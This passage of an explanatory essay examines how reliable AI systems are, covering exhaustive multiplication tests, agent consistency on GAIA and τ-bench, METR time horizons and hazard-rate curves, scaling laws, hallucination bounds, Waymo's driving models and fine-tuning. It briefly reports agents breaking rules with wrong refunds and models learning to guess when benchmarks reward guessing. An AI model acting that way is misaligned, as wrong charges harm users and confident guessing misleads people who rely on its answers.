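This test checks every product in its range, so unlike a sample of questions, it can't miss a rare failure there. GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right. The horizon can also differ between models with similar average accuracy. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, two models of different sizes both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but one had a horizon of 33 and the other 42. The third-smallest model was more accurate than the second-smallest (79.3% compared with 75.9%) but had a lower horizon (15 compared with 20).

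However, the result applies only to the prompt tested. Across five wordings of the same multiplication, the horizon of one Qwen2.5 model ranged from 26 to 43, and Sato recommends using the lowest value for anything critical. The measure is also unstable by design, since a single error on a problem of size 10 lowers a horizon of 100 to 9. Most real problems can't be arranged by size and tried exhaustively; for example, nobody could list every letter a bank's customers might write.

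Sato also gave the models no tools and, in the main tests, told them to give only the answer. A model that can use a calculator may have an unlimited horizon for multiplication, and one that writes out its reasoning usually makes fewer mistakes. Sato replies that a model has to decide when to use a calculator, and may not use one for small numbers. In January 2026, even the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often got a bracket problem of this kind wrong. These results are good evidence that models also fail on easy questions, but they don't show how often a model with ordinary tools would fail in practice.

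Later models do better on similar tests but are still not perfect. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without letting it write out any reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5. It got more than 2% of the answers wrong on each of the other 27, although label errors may account for some of that. The paper did not repeat Sato's test, so Astra may well handle 127 × 82 correctly and could first fail at larger numbers.

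### Agents that repeat the same task

An agent has more ways to fail than a model that answers single questions, because it has to choose tools, interpret what they return and decide when it has finished. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released these models between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web pages and files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the other 26.

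Each agent attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the team set the temperature (how randomly a model chooses its words) to zero, so most of the remaining variation came from tiny differences in how the computers did the calculations. In further tests, they rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the data and made a fifth of tool calls fail. After each attempt, they asked the agent how confident it was, and another language model checked the records for rule violations, such as refunding too much money. They calculated twelve scores from these results.

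Newer models were clearly better at following rules and at calibration, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. When they did break a rule, it was most often by making a wrong charge or refund. Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, though some did noticeably worse when the team merely rephrased the request.

Consistency between runs barely improved, and even the newest models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. The consistency score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds in five runs out of five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. On GAIA, the newer models' confidence scores also got no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Even a well-calibrated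 model can fail at this. If it succeeds at 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence, its average confidence is right, but its user can't tell which tasks to check.

The consistency result is hard to interpret because an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score of 1. A weak model can therefore become less consistent by starting to succeed at some tasks, which may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. The tests are also far too small to measure reliability beyond one or two nines (90% or 99%). Even if an agent succeeded at all 26 airline tasks, its failure rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 11%.

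Reliability is worth measuring separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable, and an agent that does well on a benchmark may fail when somebody rephrases the request. Some people think this is unnecessary because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that gets everything right would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence, but they answer that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers will keep setting them harder tasks.

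The objection becomes correct about consistency well before accuracy reaches 100%. An agent that succeeds on a share *a* of its runs has a consistency score of at least 1 − 4(1 − *a*), which is 0.6 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with 99.99% accuracy on a set of tasks is therefore almost perfectly consistent on those tasks. But high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the agent will handle rephrased requests well or that its remaining failures will do little harm, so the reply is correct on those points.

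### Why long tasks are harder

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, and it cannot repair a mistake. Its chance of completing the task is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it completes 90% of such tasks, and it needs about 99.99% to complete 99% of them. To have an even chance of completing a million steps, it can make no more than about one error per 1.4 million steps. This is why researchers who got language models to complete a task of that length had them vote on every step.

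Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so researchers measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR estimates this by running a model about eight times on each task and timing skilled people on the same tasks. METR then fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

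A success rate of 50% is easy to estimate but far too low for most uses. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worked out a way to convert it into other success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggests that an agent has a roughly constant hazard rate, which is its chance of failing in the next stretch of a task if it has not failed so far. A radioactive atom behaves in the same way. If the hazard rate is *h* per hour of human time, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is *e*^(−*ht*). Setting this equal to *p* gives a horizon of *T*ₚ = ln(1/*p*)/*h*. For *p* = 50% the horizon is *T*₅₀ = ln 2/*h*, and dividing one equation by the other removes *h*:

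*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability makes the horizon about ten times shorter. The formula roughly fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon should then be 19 minutes, and the measured value was 15.

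The formula also implies that an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the formula's good fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

### The hazard rate falls

People did not fit the formula. In METR's data they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate they would have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. It later turned out that AI agents did not quite fit either. Early in 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts whose hazard rate changes with age. The chance of completing a task of length *t* becomes

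*e*^(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

where λ sets the overall time scale and *k* sets the shape. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With *k* = 0.6, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). A falling hazard rate sounds like good news, and it does mean that agents complete very long tasks more often than the constant rate implies. But for a given 50% horizon, it also means that they fail more often on short ones. The formula for the horizon becomes

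*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × (ln(1/*p*) / ln 2)^(1/*k*)

With *k* = 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, rather than 1/70. Newer models have much longer time scales λ, but *k* has hardly changed.

The hazard rate can fall across a set of tasks even if the agent does not become less likely to fail as it works on any one of them. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent completes about 75% of one-hour tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, a 75% success rate at one hour would imply only about 5% at ten. The hazard rate appears to fall because the agent fails most of the hard tasks in the first few hours, so most of the tasks still in progress are easy. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and METR's data do not rule it out.

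The choice of curve greatly affects estimates at high success rates. METR's S-shaped log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but he regards all 99% horizons as "deeply uncertain".

### A worked example

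METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The first figure is a minimum because METR had too few long tasks to measure beyond it reliably. If we take it as exactly 16 hours, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 5 hours 9 minutes, about two hours longer than METR's figure. A Weibull curve with *k* of about 0.69 passes through both METR figures. The table extends this curve and two alternatives to higher success rates.

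| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate, fitted to the 50% figure only | 5 h 9 min | 14 min | 83 seconds |
| Weibull, fitted to both figures | 3 h 6 min | 2 min | 4 seconds |
| Log-logistic, fitted to both figures | 3 h 6 min | 4 min | 16 seconds |

On the Weibull curve, a model that completes two-day tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person two minutes. This result is calculated from uncertain data rather than measured. Both of METR's figures are points on a fitted log-logistic curve, so finding a Weibull curve that passes through them is not evidence that the Weibull curve is right. The last two rows differ by less than Ord's factor of twenty because both curves have to pass through the same two points.

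A longer 50% horizon implies better reliability on short tasks only if the 80% horizon grows too. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon is 24 hours and its 80% horizon is still 3 hours 6 minutes, the Weibull curve becomes flatter and the 99% horizon drops to about 40 seconds.

Settling the matter would require testing agents on many short tasks. By the rule of three, showing a 99% success rate takes about 300 tasks of similar length without a failure, and METR's original task set had only 170 tasks of all lengths. Running each task eight times does not make up for having too few tasks, because an agent may fail the same task every time. The choice of tasks also affects the 50% figure, which is easier to estimate. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

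### Newer and messier tasks

METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in *The Information* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This second-hand account does not give an 80% horizon. If the week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours and Astra's curve has the same shape as the one fitted to Mythos Preview, its 99% horizon would be about five minutes.

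Such rapid doubling would still add nines quickly. With a constant hazard rate, a horizon ten times as long means one more nine on tasks of a given length, which takes about a year at one doubling every 3.6 months. With *k* = 0.69, adding a nine takes about 17 months. If the pace and the shape of the curve stayed the same, an agent with two nines on some short task would reach six nines in four to six years. But nobody has measured whether the trend holds at such high success rates, and it would take longer if the remaining failures were harder to remove.

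The trend also comes mainly from tasks that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new tests included some tasks that a computer can't mark. Models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff judged none of those tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can easily train a model on tasks with automatic marking, so progress on those tasks may overstate progress on others.

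In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI has published about its own research work. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out because success has to be easy to judge. A few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend. But a developer who needs a very low failure rate needs it on real work, where these figures suggest that progress is lagging behind the forecasts even at an 80% success rate.

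## What pretraining at scale does to the error rate

Language models have improved partly because developers keep making them larger and pretraining them on more data. The improvement is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it, which they call scaling laws. The usual curve is a power law:

error = floor + constant × *D*^(−*a*)

Here *D* is the amount of training data, the exponent *a* sets how quickly the error falls, and the floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Similar formulas replace *D* with the number of parameters or with compute, the total amount of calculation in training.

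### The price of a nine

If the floor is zero, multiplying the data by *m* multiplies the error by *m*^(−*a*). For one more nine, *m*^(−*a*) must equal 1/10, which gives

*m* = 10^(1/*a*)

Equivalently, ten times as much data adds *a* nines. The table also shows how much more data it would take to add four nines, which would cut a failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

| Exponent *a* | Data for one more nine | Data for four more nines |
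|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times as much | 100 million times |
| 0.3 | about 2,150 times | about 20 trillion times |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^40 times |

Vance thought that each further nine takes about the same engineering effort. Under a power law, each nine multiplies the data required by the same factor, so the latest nine always needs far more data than all the earlier ones together. The two views are compatible only while the supply of data grows exponentially. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training data for Meta's Llama language models grew from 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the second generation to 14 trillion in the third. With an exponent of 0.3, that increase would cut the error by a little under half, or about a quarter of a nine.

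A floor on the error rate increases the amount of data needed. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and its floor is 0.05%. To reach 0.1%, the part above the floor has to shrink from 0.95% to 0.05%, a factor of 19. With an exponent of 0.5, that takes 361 times the data, compared with 100 times if there were no floor, and no amount of data would bring the error rate below 0.05%.

### Prediction loss and real failures

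Most published exponents describe loss rather than failures, so they cannot be used directly in this formula. A language model's loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model can lower its loss by giving higher probability to commas and stock phrases where they occur, without making fewer serious mistakes.

Error rate can fall much more slowly than training loss as networks grow. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 small image classifiers on the same 50,000 pictures from 100 classes. In a plain design, the error rate fell from 58% to 25% as the number of parameters grew about 216-fold, which gives an exponent of 0.156. At that rate, one nine takes 2.6 million times as many parameters. The exponent for the same networks' training loss was 0.84, which would wrongly imply that a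 nine takes only 16 times as many.

Even the estimate of 2.6 million may be too low, because the exponents shrank as the networks grew. In a second design, meant to use little compute, the curve was almost flat by 20 million parameters. But all the networks were trained on the same 50,000 images, so larger ones might have kept improving with more data.

Alnemari and colleagues also looked at which pictures the networks got wrong. By their figures, about one in eight of the largest plain network's errors was on a picture that the smallest got right. With scale, accuracy on the five hardest classes rose from 10% to 53%. The error rate on those classes therefore fell from 90% to 47%, a smaller proportional drop than in the average error rate.

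For language models, loss is often a poor guide to performance on particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate. The pattern also depended on details of the test. One set of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another. On a reading task, measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets looked better.

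Some of this irregularity comes from the measurements. In one study, a third task seemed to have no trend only because the models tested covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may make such forecasts reliable. Developers still can't assume that a falling loss will lower the particular failure rate they care about, but this result doesn't show that larger models fail to improve.

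Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, avoided the problem by fitting success rates directly. They tested the Pythia family of models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. If *C* is the training compute, their curve is

−log(success rate) = floor + constant × *C*^(−*α*)

When success is nearly certain, −log(success rate) almost equals the failure rate, so each extra nine again requires 10^(1/*α*) times the compute. With one attempt per problem, *α* was about 0.12 and the floor was about 2, which means that a model with unlimited compute would still solve only 14% of the problems. With 10,000 attempts per problem, at least one of which had to be correct, the floor vanished and *α* rose to 0.375. An extra nine then requires about 460 times the compute instead of more than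 100 million times, but only for a user who can recognise the correct answer among 10,000.

The 14% limit applied only to a particular family of models trained in a particular way. OpenAI's o1 later solved nearly all of the cleaned GSM8K problems. A fitted curve can't be used to predict what a different method would achieve, and even within one family it is reliable only over a limited range of compute. Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably predict their largest model's success rate only from models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the error rate tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability.

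### Why rare cases take so long to learn

A simple calculation shows how a long tail can produce a power law. Suppose a network handles every kind of situation that it met in training and fails on every other kind. Rank the kinds from the most common to the rarest, and let the frequency of the kind at rank *r* be proportional to *r*^(−*s*), with *s* greater than 1. After *D* examples, the network has typically met the kinds that occur more often than about once in *D*, which are those up to a rank proportional to *D*^(1/*s*). Adding up the frequencies of all the rarer kinds gives

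failure rate ∝ *D*^(−(*s* − 1)/*s*)

The exponent *a* is therefore (*s* − 1)/*s*. If *s* is 2, the kind at rank 100 is a quarter as common as the kind at rank 50, *a* is 0.5, and each additional nine of reliability takes 100 times as much data. If *s* is 1.1, the tail is much heavier, *a* is about 0.09, and each additional nine takes 100 billion times as much data. Whether the same learner can reach high reliability with a practical amount of data depends on how much of the task lies in its tail.

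Real networks can do better than this because they generalise. A car that has learned to stop for pedestrians will probably stop for one in a dinosaur costume. But networks can also do worse, since one example of a situation is often not enough to learn how to handle it. Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that when data have a long tail, a learner must memorise some rare examples to get close to the lowest possible error, because it may see only one example of a given kind. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answered factual questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents dealt with the subject.

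More training reduces the tail, but some of it may be impossible to remove. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in which most of a pretrained network stays fixed and only its last layer learns from *N* new examples. The correct answer to each input varies randomly around an average, by a little for most inputs and by a great deal for a few. A number *β* describes how rare these hard inputs are. The network makes one prediction, and it fails if none of *k* random draws of the correct answer is close to that prediction. Levi shows that this is mathematically similar to letting a model make *k* attempts and having a perfect checker pick out any correct one.

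For large *k*, the failure rate is proportional to *k*^(−*b*), where

*b* = the smaller of *β* and *γ*(*N*)

and *γ*(*N*) grows as training makes the network's predictions more accurate. The exponent *b* is the number of nines that ten times as many attempts will add. Early in training, the network's own inaccuracy makes many ordinary inputs behave like hard ones, so *γ* is small and extra attempts help little. Training removes these artificial hard cases until *γ* passes *β*. After that, the remaining tail consists of inputs whose answers really do vary, and more training can lower the failure rate by a constant factor but can't improve the exponent.

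Levi found the same pattern in two small experiments. One used pictures that people had labelled differently, and the other trained a small language model on up to 6,309 worked solutions from a larger model. In both, *b* rose with the amount of training and then levelled off.

This theory assumes repeated attempts and a perfect checker, but a car approaching a junction gets only one attempt. The model is also linear, and Levi expects that a stronger network may have a different limit. Which errors are irreducible also depends on the network's input. If a picture of an animal is so blurry that people disagree about what it shows, no amount of training on blurry pictures will settle which animal it is, but a sharper camera might.

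### Facts that appear only once

For some kinds of fact, theorists have proved a minimum error rate. The argument starts with Alan Turing's way of estimating how much a sample has missed. The chance that an item with frequency *f* is absent from *n* samples and then appears in the next is *f*(1 − *f*)^*n*. The item's expected contribution to the share of samples that appear exactly once is *f*(1 − *f*)^(*n* − 1), which is almost the same. Summing both over all items shows that this share estimates the chance that the next sample will be new. If 20% of the facts in a collection of documents appear there only once, about 20% of the facts in further documents will be new.

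Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply this to "arbitrary" facts, which no rule determines, such as who ate a tuna sandwich where last Tuesday. A well-calibrated model of such text has to leave about 20% of its probability for facts it has not seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, and under some assumptions about how facts are distributed,

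rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The bound holds even if the training data contain no errors. Pretraining also tends to produce calibrated models, because rescaling probabilities that are systematically too high or too low reduces the loss.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They show that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Take a test that is half valid statements and half random errors, and use the language model to sort them. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

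generation error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements and *δ* measures miscalibration at that threshold. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it gives that error a substantial probability and will sometimes generate it. If it wrongly rejects valid statements, it gives them too little probability, and a calibrated model must put the missing probability on other statements below the threshold. When valid statements are few compared with errors, most of it has to go to errors.

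In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower by 2/364, because each person has 364 wrong birthdays, and by (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. For a billion examples, each correction is about half a percentage point, so a calibrated model should get at least about 19% wrong.

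These corrections matter for very low failure rates. If only one birthday fact in 100,000 appears once, the corrections are larger than the share of such facts, and the theorem gives no minimum error rate. The theorem explains why a pretrained model can be stuck below one nine on obscure facts, but it is little help in judging whether a model can go from four nines to eight on common ones.

The bound doesn't apply to facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that *The Shining*'s publication date, by contrast, has to be learned through repetition. The bound also doesn't prevent a model from looking facts up or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to every question it couldn't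 answer. The bound doesn't apply to such a system because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text, but that doesn't matter to somebody who wants correct answers.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. According to *Innovation* (2026), a fact in the original framework is any statement that the source of the documents could produce, so a correct new discovery can count as a hallucination. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in experiments that the size of the relationship varied considerably between models and datasets, and they relied only on its general direction.

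Even if pretraining causes these errors, fine-tuning could in principle teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think progress has been slow because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so on those nine even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average. They propose telling the model that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty for a mistake is nine points at *t* = 90% and would be 999,999 points at six nines (*t* = 99.9999%).

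The point about scoring is mathematically certain, but how much scoring contributes to hallucination is less clear. Kalai and colleagues did not retrain a model under the new scoring rules to see how much its errors would fall. Developers can already train models with whatever penalties they like, even if public leaderboards use others.

### New conditions and misleading data

Pretraining on broad data can also help when a model meets inputs unlike those in its fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found that it helps with only some kinds of distribution shift. If all the photographs used for fine-tuning were taken in daylight, a pretrained model may still work on night scenes because its pretraining data included some. But if 90% of the cats in those photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors,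 the model may learn to use the background as a clue and then misclassify cats that are outdoors. A cat on a lawn isn't an unfamiliar sight, so pretraining on unusual scenes doesn't solve this problem.

For a simple linear classifier, they proved that this division is exact:

final weights = part set by the fine-tuning data + part left over from pretraining

The part left over from pretraining affects only features that never vary in the fine-tuning data. For example, if every photograph is bright, fine-tuning does not change how the pretrained model responds to darkness. But the fine-tuning data alone determine how the model uses the background if it varies along with the animal.

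Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether large networks, which are not linear, behave similarly. Among 78 image classifiers trained without pretraining, accuracy on new test sets closely tracked accuracy on the original one. They then compared 55 pretrained models with that trend. On sketches of the same objects, some did much better than the trend predicted. On new photographs that closely resembled the old ones, the best model beat the trend by only 1.8 percentage points. The largest model had a billion parameters and had learned from 2 billion captioned images. In artificial tests, pretraining helped with upside-down pictures and unfamiliar tints, but hardly at all when a tint had been a misleading clue to the answer.

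A pretrained model that stays on the trend can still be better than one trained from scratch, because it may be more accurate on both test sets. Scale gave no special protection against misleading clues, but better fine-tuning data did. A pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 carefully balanced pictures classified hair colour more robustly than one fine-tuned on a complete standard dataset of celebrity faces. These experiments all concern images. A chatbot with little fine-tuning may depend more on the biases in its pretraining data, and a larger dataset of the same kind would repeat those biases.

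### Waymo's driving models

Driving is a good test of whether lower loss means fewer failures, because a simulator can count the failures. Baniodeh and colleagues, at the driverless-car company Waymo, trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on data from about 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of human driving. Each network received the road layout, the traffic lights and five seconds of movement by nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. It then predicted how up to eight of these road users would move over the next 11 seconds, choosing each small movement from a fixed list, much as a language model predicts words.

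The loss fell as a power law in compute, as it does for language models. The study's two main exponents, 0.63 and 0.44, describe the best way to divide a compute budget between network size and training data. With ten times the compute, the best network has about 4.3 times as many parameters and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving networks were also about 50 times smaller than language models with the same compute, so they used their budget on far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a network needs a great many examples to find enough uncommon ones.

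Waymo then fine-tuned the networks to plan a car's route and ran them in 30-second simulated scenes selected to be interesting. A network failed a scene if it caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as pretraining compute rose. Earlier studies had often found that better predictions did not lead to better driving, but they compared networks of different designs. Waymo changed only the scale of its networks, which makes its result more convincing.

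Lower loss went with better driving, but the study measured driving by how well the model imitated a person. The failure count includes both collisions and harmless differences in pace, so it doesn't show how quickly collisions alone became rarer. Compute varied by little more than a factor of 100, which Baniodeh and colleagues say is too short a range to establish a power law for failures. Their curves also fit better when they include a floor. They think the floor is more likely to come from limited data, overlapping examples and the simplified description of each scene than from real unpredictability in traffic.

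The dataset is also too small to include many of the failures that matter most. At the average American rate, 5.6 million miles of driving would include about ten reported crashes and 0.06 deaths. A network can learn to avoid fatal crashes without examples of them, because it can learn from people braking in time. But it has to learn about the rarest dangers almost entirely by generalising from milder ones.

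### Can scale alone reach many nines?

The best reason to think that pretrained and fine-tuned networks can become almost perfectly reliable is that many of the rare cases they get wrong may not be separate facts. A model that memorises products needs an example of each one, whereas a model that learns how to multiply can work them all out. Learning a rule removes errors on many rare cases at once, so the failure rate can fall much faster than a power law fitted to weaker models would suggest. The hallucination bounds do not apply to cases that a rule covers, and on GSM8K later models did far better than the limit fitted to earlier ones.

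Learning most of a rule is much easier than applying it without error. GPT-5.2, for instance, could multiply but got 127 × 82 wrong. The clearest examples of whole classes of error disappearing involve more than scale. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, whose developers used reinforcement learning to train it to reason, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered one.

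Where the tail does consist of separate cases, each additional nine takes far more data. If a driving model's failure rate fell as a power law in miles of data, with an exponent of 0.3, adding one nine would take 12 billion miles instead of Waymo's 5.6 million. The fleet of 3,000 cars imagined earlier, driving day and night, would need 18 years to collect them. Adding four nines would take 20 trillion times the original data. Scale might add a nine or two in a field where data are plentiful and the tail is light, but present evidence gives little reason to expect it to reduce failures from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

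These estimates assume that training examples arrive at their natural frequency, but developers can change that frequency. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million miles and a developer finds or simulates enough cases to make it one training example in a thousand, the network trains on it a thousand times as often without any increase in the total number of examples. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 4 million driving demonstrations in which adding more rare scenarios brought significant gains. But the developer has to know which situations are missing, and the ones nobody has thought of will stay as rare in the training data as they are on the road.

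## What fine-tuning and adversarial training add

A pretrained network imitates its data, including the mistakes. In fine-tuning, developers choose which behaviour to encourage and which inputs to train it on. They can specify this behaviour through examples, human ratings or automatic rewards.

### How each method changes a model

Training on examples works like pretraining, but the data are questions paired with good answers. It makes bad answers less probable only by making good ones more probable.

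Human ratings let developers penalise bad answers directly. People compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

An answer that the reward model scores two points higher than another should win 88% of comparisons between them. The language model then writes many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice, and the reward model is also a neural network that makes errors.

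Automatic rewards come from a program that checks the result, for example by running the code a model has written. This makes millions of attempts practical, and a model can discover methods that nobody demonstrated. It will also learn to guess if a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know".

With either kind of reward, a simple version of the training rule is

change in parameters ∝ (reward − average reward) × direction that makes the model's answer more probable

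The model therefore learns only from what it does during training. If an agent deletes the wrong file once in a million tasks and trains on 100,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that it never makes this mistake in training. A harsher penalty for the mistake would then make no difference, because it would never be applied.

All three methods adjust parameters that the network also uses for other inputs, so they change its behaviour on those inputs too. This is how a model fine-tuned on thousands of requests can handle millions of others. But training directly corrects the model only on the inputs used in training. Its behaviour on other inputs depends on what it learned in pretraining and partly on luck.

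### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much a network's behavior depends on chance. They trained the same networks repeatedly and changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines, among other things, a network's starting parameters. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data. Such networks may behave very differently on other data.

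In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier 30 times. On ordinary pictures, average accuracy was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across the 30 resulting networks. On low-contrast versions of the pictures, average accuracy fell to 46.2% and the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the low-contrast ones.

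Another experiment fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal scans, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy varied more on scans from a camera type absent from the training data than on scans from familiar types. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would therefore get a better or worse system depending on which copy it received.

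Language models showed the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model BERT and fine-tuned each 20 times to work out what pronouns refer to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a model's gender bias for each occupation and the share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

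A very large test on ordinary inputs could not reliably distinguish such models, even if one would fail far more often in unusual conditions. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for each behaviour that an application requires. A developer could train several copies and keep the one that does best on those tests, probably without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs, but this helps only with the conditions the tests cover.

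### When fine-tuning damages what pretraining taught

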